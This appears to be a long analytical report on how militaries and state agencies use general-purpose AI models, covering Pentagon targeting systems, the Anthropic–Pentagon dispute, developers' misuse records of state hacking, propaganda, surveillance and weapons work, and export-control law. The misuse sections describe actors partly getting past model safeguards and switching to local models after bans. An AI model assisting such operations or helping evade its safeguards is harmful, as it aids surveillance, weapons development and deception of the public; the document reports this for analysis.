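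Targeting and intelligence work runs on separate, classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies could deploy AI on these networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the open-weight developer Reflection. A January strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not added the testing staff this would need. The military tests a narrow system once and relies on the result for years, but suppliers replace general-purpose models too often for that.

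Allen had expected every successor to Maven to need its own labelled images, but the Pentagon replaced Claude with other commercial language models within months. That speed is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose model needs little adaptation. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Belfiore reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations. Both men had reasons to play down the loss, so their judgements of quality deserve little weight, but the Pentagon did make the change.

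Changing models still took work. Michael said earlier in the year that he could not simply switch on other models, because fitting any model into a protected classified system takes a lot of effort. That work arises from the network and the harness, and the Pentagon would have to repeat it for each new supplier, but it didn't have to teach the new models targeting.

### Hacking and influence work

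The evidence of deployment is strong for targeting. Named officials have described a working system, its users and its results, though Claude's exact role remains disputed. Public reports on hacking and influence work mostly concern access, contracts and plans.

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had built American intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, on a top-secret network with no connection to the internet. Analysts could use it to ask questions about secret documents, but its deployment doesn't show that anybody used it to break into computers. Forbes reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on foreign networks, had agreed to pay a start-up called Twenty up to $12.6 million. Twenty's job advertisements asked for people to build automated attack tools and to work with software that coordinates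 several AI agents. One also mentioned developing personas, or invented online identities. If the advertisements reflect the work, a single small supplier was recruiting for skills that hacking units and propagandists both use.

Evidence of deployment is weakest for influence work. In August 2025, The Intercept reported on a US Special Operations Command document listing technology the command wanted, including systems of several cooperating language models to influence foreign audiences and suppress opposing arguments. The document shows that officers thought such a system worth paying for, but not that they bought one. Nor does it show that the system would persuade anyone, and covert arguments had little effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

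In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described a system for collecting personal data on individuals and using generative AI to write posts aimed at them. GoLaxy denied much of what the researchers concluded. AI companies' records of misuse by their customers are a separate source of evidence about hacking and propaganda by foreign states.

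The difference between the fields is partly a difference in disclosure. Generals publicize targeting systems and defend their budgets, whereas a hacking unit loses its advantage if it describes its tools, and covert propagandists cannot admit to their work at all. The lack of official confirmation is therefore not evidence that agencies use the models less for hacking and propaganda.

### Chinese military use of open-weight models

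The evidence on China's armed forces comes largely from research papers, patents and procurement notices. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had fine-tuned an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT, which answered questions for military users. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta could not stop it because it had already published the weights.

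Chinese open-weight models have since become the obvious choice for China's military. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and found about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

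These records are better evidence of intentions than of use. A patent protects an idea that its owner may never build, and a tender shows only that a unit wanted something. The Xi'an figure comes from the researchers themselves and measures the speed of the assessments, not their quality. But a dozen tenders within a year of DeepSeek's rise suggest that units across the army were trying to buy the same general-purpose model for different jobs, as the theory predicts.

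The Chinese army can also use open-weight models without any developer's agreement. American forces depended on a developer's terms, which became the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes the dispute that followed. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and it refused on 26 February. The war in Iran began two days later, while Claude was still in Maven.

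On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended in early September, and Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work had moved. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre.

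The government argues that elected officials and the armed forces answer for military operations, so a supplier should not be able to forbid something the law allows. A restriction could also take effect in the middle of a mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that companies should not interfere in particular operations but argued that they may set broad limits on what they sell.

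The disagreement matters most where the law permits a use that Anthropic wanted to exclude, and the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) suggests that this overlap is large. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement, but it requires senior officials to review whether such weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The military also buys commercial data that includes Americans' personal information without asking a judge. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have secured either exclusion Anthropic wanted.

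Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. Vincent reports that in late August a federal district court in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation and its actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Katsas, writing for the two-judge majority, held that the department had ample support for seeing Claude's continued use as a security risk. Judge Henderson dissented. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as such a risk.

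Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

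The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any separation by contract. A developer that promises to keep its model out of certain uses must be able to refuse requests, change the model or withdraw it. If a customer may treat that ability as a security risk, it has a reason to prefer suppliers that cannot enforce their restrictions. Google's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University cites.

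Anthropic's two exclusions also did not follow the old divisions between military, cyber and influence programs. They allowed targeting in which a human decides, and the military used Claude in that kind of system. They did not mention hacking foreign networks or propaganda abroad. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both exclusions, it could have used one model in all three fields. A single supplier's terms also have little effect when other suppliers are ready to replace it.

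### What has stayed separate

James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, told Harper's conference audience that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. Secret information therefore reaches a commercial model mainly through the harness, when a user asks a question, and does not change the developer's weights. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund its own data centres under a program called AI Arsenal. There it could fine-tune a model on secret material, and the military version would begin to differ from the one civilians use.

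ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles unclassified paperwork, while ChatGPT in Maven works on separate, classified networks. The two also differ in suppliers and methods.

Authority over this work is still divided, though less than before. In targeting, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies the database, the NGA supplies imagery and Central Command chooses what to strike. The NGA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office shared responsibility for Maven until March 2026, when the deputy defense secretary ordered all of it moved to the AI office. That office also works on GenAI.mil, so it now oversees both targeting software and office chatbots. Cyber Command and Special Operations Command remain separate, with their own missions and legal limits.

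Models reduce the separation between staffs more directly than any other kind of separation, as the cell of 20 people suggests. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and the NGA still have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military headquarters, and their knowledge stays in their own systems. In Minab, this had terrible consequences because the people who built the strike package never saw the analyst's 2019 note. Some targeting experts now want to connect those systems and add more AI to them, which would remove some of the remaining separation.

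## What AI companies found in their own misuse records

Some of the people who hack, spy and spread propaganda for foreign states use American AI models for part of that work. Several developers examine this traffic and publish descriptions of users they have banned. These records are among the best public evidence on hacking and propaganda, but they come from the companies that sell the models and cover only the users those companies caught.

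The largest set of cases is in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation, in which other companies copied Claude. The users worked with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case, a distillation campaign, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they are evidence that these kinds of misuse have happened but not of how often.

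### Users who worked in several fields

One Iran-linked account combined targeting, hacking and surveillance. Its user had Claude compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region, including a list of American personnel, from public information. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in shipboard equipment, designed parts of a surveillance system for the Iranian state meant to track people through their cars and phones, and analysed the membership of a private Telegram group. Anthropic reports no attack based on the handbooks. Because their sources were public, Claude probably helped mainly by saving the user time.

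CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* puts this case in the context of the war between the United States and Iran. Claude was the language model in Maven when that war began, so the Americans and the Iran-linked user both used Claude models for work connected with targeting, though only the Americans had Anthropic's permission.

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group created in 2017. Most of the content praised the government and Wagner and attacked France and the opposition. The user also forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry and kept updated files on opposition politicians. Claude also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and recommended which employees to keep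 or dismiss. It refused the user's request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

Anthropic links this user to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner, and believes that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took control of Politology in late 2023. Prigozhin had brought propaganda and security work close together before general-purpose models existed. Claude made it easier to combine them, and one person could now handle much of the work.

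Hacking can also give a group knowledge of weapons technology. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence bodies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The group then spent several days working out how the system was built, which parts it used and who supplied them. Spies have always stolen weapons designs, so the theft alone is weak evidence of what AI changes. The case would be more significant if the same model had helped both to steal the design and to understand it. Anthropic says Claude helped with the intrusions and with sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but not whether it did the engineering analysis.

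In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist combined hacking with political campaigning, attacking 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks and getting into at least 14 of them. The activist then used Claude to build a search engine, published on the dark web, that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

Two Iranian surveillance units, which Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies, held 16 accounts between them. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, relied on Claude for engineering and built tools that collected the identities of social media users. The units had no code or staff in common, but both fed the same central case-management system, and each asked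 Claude to fix the same problems with it. A third user, who worked at the same place as one of the units, had Claude imitate three Iranian writers and prepare stories for the Supreme Leader's succession. Anthropic counts this propagandist as a separate actor because, as far as it could see, the surveillance and propaganda were not part of one program.

Political and commercial work were harder to tell apart. In Kenya, one user had Claude write batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous praise for a government minister, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. Someone who saw only the template, or only the model, could not have distinguished the influence operation from the marketing.

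### Small teams in place of specialist staff

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. Its members had one copy of Claude write guidance software, another do research and a third review the code. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, they asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. Anthropic banned the group, but this did not end the program because the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

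A small team of Russian freelancers set out to build a swarm of attack drones that would choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew. Claude wrote much of the software, but the freelancers had to train their own image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". This part of targeting still required a specialised system, as it had for Cukor's team. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic connected with the group did only ordinary freelance work. The team said it had money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not confirm this.

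The closest parallel to Maven came from China. A user built software for jamming and suppressing an opponent's air defences, which had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It ranked radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability and planned several days of missions against them. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases. Anthropic believes that the user was a defence researcher and found links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Unlike Maven, which uses live intelligence, the software ran on a simulation, and nothing in the account shows that the Chinese army adopted it. The user had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so the work could continue after the ban.

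According to Anthropic, the makers of all these weapons already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. Claude therefore did the work of programmers more than that of weapons engineers. The failed rocket is consistent with this, although the hardware could have caused the failure as easily as the software.

Claude replaced analysts and linguists in surveillance work. A Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts became a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. Another Chinese user, who spoke no Arabic, spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army, while Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Jacob Klein,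 who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

Small teams also make programs harder to identify from outside, because payrolls, offices and technical skill are now weaker clues to who runs them. One hacking operation in the Chinese city of Changsha, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Within a month, one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment. Investigators used to treat that kind of output as a sign of a state program. Anthropic now concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

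### Requests that Chinese companies passed to Claude

Anthropic found that Moonshot AI had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools. Both companies also saved Claude's answers as training data for their own models.

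A Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside army facilities. The customer wanted to know whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek's customers included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. Another DeepSeek customer handled data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and that customer's requests exposed working login details for a government database.

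These people had presumably chosen a Chinese model at least partly to keep their data away from Americans, but an American company received it anyway. Relaying also makes a product's name a less reliable guide to the model behind it. A researcher counting Chinese officials who use Kimi may include some whose answers came from Claude, and someone testing Kimi through Moonshot's servers may be testing Claude instead. Downloading the weights and running them locally avoids both problems, which makes it the safer choice for an army with secrets.

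The US government agrees with Anthropic about the copying. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies that same week of systematically distilling American models. The separate claim that the companies used Claude to answer their customers rests on the records of Anthropic, their competitor.

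### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has also found users who gave one model several jobs in an influence operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They used ChatGPT to write their posts, write code for managing accounts on several platforms, and polish their internal work reports. Google has also reported on misuse, and published a tracker of distillation attempts earlier in 2026.

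But OpenAI's most detailed case suggests that large propaganda offices still exist. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operation also ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers.

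That program also combined fields. Its reported tactics included mass posting, hacking dissidents' livestreams, forging documents and impersonating American officials. Hundreds of people did this work, more than the Internet Research Agency employed in its American group in 2016. Evidently AI had not removed the need for a large staff, at least for an organisation that could afford one.

Two operations that OpenAI stopped in October 2026 also relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians created a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees seem to have written much of the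 published research themselves, while ChatGPT helped produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI's evidence pointed to Politology, which Anthropic also connected with the user in Bangui. If both companies are right, Politology used two American models on two continents.

The Iranian operation pitched articles to real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets. It concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier. Such operations seem to favour fake expertise. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had reported banning Russian accounts that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel.

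### How many people the propaganda reached

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases.

| Operation | Rating | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a minister | 1 | Stayed among fake accounts and local influencers |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 2 | 8,913 articles, little visible engagement |
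| Malaysian election platform sold by a Turkish company | 2 | About 1,000 fake accounts, no sign that real communities took up the content |
| Iranian opposition movement in exile | 2 | Spread through its own media and accounts |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | 3 | Channels close to the Revolutionary Guard shared the content |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 3 | Videos on several platforms, no sign of a wider audience |
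| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 3 | Several platforms, effect on officials unknown |
| Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets |

In the ninth case, staff used Claude to write for Russian state media. Their output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went on air. Anthropic found that most content across the nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that content reached the most people when state media distributed it.

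The scale measures how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it. The Bangladeshi operation got a middling rating of 3 because its videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached people outside the accounts that posted them.

OpenAI reports that a Russian user connected with the propaganda network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI attributes the difference to the accounts, not the text. The campaign against Takaichi did worse. None of its YouTube videos got more than four views, and its most viewed cartoon on the art site Pixiv got 108.

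These results show a limit to how much a general-purpose model helps a propagandist. A model can do much of the writing that the Internet Research Agency paid people to do, but a propagandist still needs established accounts, broadcasters or paid promotion to reach an audience. Generated text is therefore most useful to organisations that already have an audience, such as Russian state media.

The two October 2026 operations had more impact. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated them 4 and 5, the first time it had reported what it considers high-impact campaigns. Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the Iranians' social media comments got few views, according to Antoniuk. As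 with Rybar, the operations reached people when they could use someone else's audience.

The persuasion experiments paid their participants, so they could not settle whether strangers will talk to a model at length. A fraud case offers some evidence. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most 94 per user. Those users were looking for company and thought they had found it, so the result may not carry over to politics. But the People's Mojahedin, the exiled opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist and hold live political conversations with his contacts in Iran.

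### The banned hackers

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each user's activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Of these users, 69 percent had sought help with developing tools, mostly malware, and only 54 had used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most hackers were therefore using Claude for programming before an attack, and few relied on it for decisions once they were inside.

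Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them, so a user who built working malware but had no known victim still got a substantial score. Adding them is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

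The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw more users asking for help inside networks those users had already entered, which better detection would not obviously explain. The figures don't show that more attacks succeeded.

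The highest score, 100, went to a suspected state espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 of the catalogued techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk users did, but their harness set them apart because it let Claude carry out a long chain of steps with little human direction. Technical skill was also a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. A developer that publishes its model's weights never sees the harnesses users build around them, so it would miss the best warning sign in this study.

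### What the records leave out

None of these publications gives the share of users who are spies, weapons makers or propagandists. Guru and colleagues included only accounts they had enough detail on, and the September report included only striking cases. The closest thing to a base rate is from biology, where Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and a few had notable potential for misuse. If weapons and surveillance work follows the same pattern, the selected cases make these users look much worse than a random sample of them would.

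What counts as misuse also depends on Anthropic's rules. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so military work by anyone there is a violation. American officers who use Claude for targeting are authorised customers and don't appear in the records. All six weapons cases involve China, Russia or Yemen. The surveillance and propaganda cases are less skewed towards these countries, and include the Emirates, Mali and a company that seems to be Israeli and Singaporean. An American influence operation would break the same rules, but Anthropic has not reported one.

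Detection is also uneven. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that its investigators look for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. Single exchanges often look harmless. One procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy European goods through other countries, and described this to the bureau's director as a way around European trade controls, but each request to Claude was for a price quotation, a tender document or a list of suppliers. Anthropic found the Bangui operation after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Operations that nobody reports may well continue, so these records are also of limited use for verifying an agreement.

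Users of open-weight models are missing from the records. Klein told Axios that some users moved to such models once Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too much trouble. The Malian system runs on local models and went into service despite the ban on its designer. Chinese law enforcement was running DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines when OpenAI found its user. If the most careful users leave first, careless users will make up a growing share of the records.

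The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the model. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group. When it writes that one person did the work of a team, it is estimating how many people the work would otherwise have taken. Some of the figures come from the users, such as the millions of views on the Malaysian platform's dashboard and the number of Iranians whom the surveillance unit said it had profiled. The campaign against Takaichi is the closest thing to a test, because it went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Both that campaign and most of the propaganda that Claude helped to write failed to find an audience.

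## Export control lists and the test of what an item is designed for

A company can ban only the customers it notices breaking its own rules. Export controls are laws that allow a government to stop goods, software or technical knowledge from reaching a foreign army, police force or company. Many countries base their controls on lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China, Israel or Iran.

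### How the lists work

The Wassenaar Arrangement's Munitions List covers items for military use, and its Dual-Use List covers items that also have civilian uses, such as certain computers, sensors and lasers. The lists have legal force only once a member writes them into its own law, and members do this on different dates, according to the arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) applies directly in every EU country. A guide from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, uses the Wassenaar lists as they stood in December 2023. In December 2025 the members agreed changes in areas including lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no changes on AI.

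Many entries set a technical threshold. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), for example, a computer needs a licence if its "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). The exporter takes the speed of each processor, counting only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results. If a machine has 77 one-teraflop vector processors that share memory, adding one more raises its score from 69.3 to 70.2, and it then needs a licence under this entry.

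Nobody can do this kind of calculation for an AI model. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that the main multilateral regimes did not explicitly classify advanced AI models as dual-use. The Dual-Use List has an entry for "neural computers", but it defines them as hardware that can itself change the strength of the connections between its parts, which excludes a model running on ordinary chips. An exporter therefore has to rely on the general rules for software and technology.

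A trained model fits awkwardly into both classes, software and technology. The lists define software as programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer, but a model's weights are numbers that a program uses. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The examples of technology include "models", but the word appears between "diagrams" and "formulae", so the drafters presumably meant engineering models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, thinks the definition could conceivably include AI models, training data and algorithms. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) includes "algorithms" among the examples in its definition for military items but not in its definition for dual-use items.

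The choice between software and technology matters because the tests differ. Software needs a licence if an entry describes it, or if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for such an item, meaning it is "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance or functions. If an engineer uses a general-purpose model to find errors in the code for a military radar, the radar's range and accuracy still come from the radar design, so the design is required technology and the model is not.

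An item can have many uses and still be controlled. Required technology stays under control even when it could also be used in uncontrolled products, and different products may share it. A general-purpose model falls outside the controls because nobody designed it for a controlled item and no controlled function depends on it in particular.

Two important exemptions apply. One covers software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without much help. The other covers software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass it on. Copyrighted material can still qualify. The members have already removed the retail exemption for encryption software, but encryption software in the public domain is still exempt.

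Governments can also control items that are not on any list. According to SIPRI, these end-use or "catch-all" controls may cover software and technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. No UN arms embargo applies to China or Russia, and both can veto one, so military-use controls limited to embargoed countries do not cover exports to their armed forces. Individual governments can go further, and the United States has applied export controls to whole AI models.

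### Four items put through the tests

Suppose a British company wants to supply a foreign defence ministry with an image model that it trained on labelled military targets, a closed general-purpose model, and a targeting harness built around that closed model. It also plans to publish an open-weight general-purpose model. The answers below are unofficial readings of the legal texts. Authorities could differ on several of them because, as SIPRI points out, some states interpret "specially designed or modified" more strictly than others.

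| Test | Image model trained on military targets | Closed general-purpose model | Open-weight general-purpose model | Targeting harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an entry describe it? | Yes, as software for military target-recognition equipment | No | No | Yes, as military command and intelligence software |
| Specially designed or modified for a controlled item? | Yes | No | No, unless someone fine-tunes it for one | Yes |
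| Required for a controlled item? | Probably, along with its training data | Probably not | Probably not | Its technical designs probably are |
| Exempt as retail or public-domain? | No, if the company keeps it private | Doubtful | Generally yes | No |
| Could an end-use control apply? | Yes, but the lists already cover it | Yes, depending on the customer | Hardly, once anyone can download it | Yes, but the lists already cover it |
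| Licence needed? | Yes | Only for some customers and uses | Probably not | Yes |

The image model is the easiest to classify. The UK list covers equipment specially designed for military use that detects, recognises or identifies targets, and software specially designed to operate it. If the company trained the same kind of model on traffic camera images to count cars, it would need no licence under these entries. The two models might have the same architecture and differ only in their training images.

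For this reason SIPRI suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would rarely count as required, even for a model that itself needs a licence. Selecting and labelling data for a particular goal is much stronger evidence of what the developer intends. Many arms makers collect and label their own data, which makes the judgement easier. Clear examples are the millions of labelled military objects used for Maven and the combat footage that the Russian freelancers sorted into "enemy" and "friendly".

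The data may even have its own entry on the Munitions List, which covers any "library" specially designed for use with listed military equipment. The list defines a library as a collection of technical information that can improve a system's performance. A set of labelled pictures for a target detector seems to fit this wording, though the drafters probably had databases such as radar signatures in mind.

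The closed general-purpose model meets neither the design test nor the "required" test. The defence ministry's interest in it does not change that, since the company also built it for insurers and software firms. It is doubtful that the retail exemption applies, because customers do not install anything. The weights stay in Britain, so it is hard to argue that the company has exported the model.

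Fine-tuning could change whether a model is controlled. Britain controls any "software" specially designed or modified for military use. The 2022 Wassenaar text is narrower and ties military software to listed equipment or to particular functions. A model fine-tuned as a general assistant for army staff might therefore need a licence in Britain but not in a country that had copied the Wassenaar wording.

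The public-domain exemption probably takes the open-weight model outside the control lists. It would probably still apply if the model's licence forbade military use, as Meta's did for Llama, because such a licence restricts how people use the model more than it restricts passing it on. People can then adapt the published model wherever they are. Chinese researchers made the military chatbot ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama themselves, so no exporter had to apply for a licence to export the military version.

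The harness needs a licence even though the model inside it doesn't. The Munitions List covers "automated command and control systems" and gives their main functions as collecting and processing information, displaying the situation, calculating how to allocate forces, and preparing data for decisions. This description closely fits the Maven Smart System. Another entry covers software specially designed for military command and intelligence.

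A general-purpose computer is not a military item. But the Munitions List covers software that enables unlisted equipment to do the work of listed military equipment, and a computer with that software installed may itself count as military equipment. A general-purpose model inside a targeting harness is in much the same position.

The controls mostly apply to the harness, the labelled data and the customer. This works reasonably well for companies that sell finished targeting systems abroad, because they have to ship the software, install it and train the users. It works badly against a customer who builds the harness at home. The Chinese user whose software planned simulated attacks on Taiwan wrote it with Claude's help instead of buying a targeting product. As general-purpose models do more of the work, a harness also needs less specialised code, which leaves foreign suppliers with less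 to export.

### The precedent of intrusion software

The Wassenaar members have tried before to control a kind of software by what it does. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers dual-use export controls, dates the decision to 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) includes a new definition of "tape-laying machines", which make aircraft parts and are typical of what the members usually dealt with.

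The lists define "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The controls apply to systems and software specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. A company that sells police forces a system for breaking into phones would need a licence for the system.

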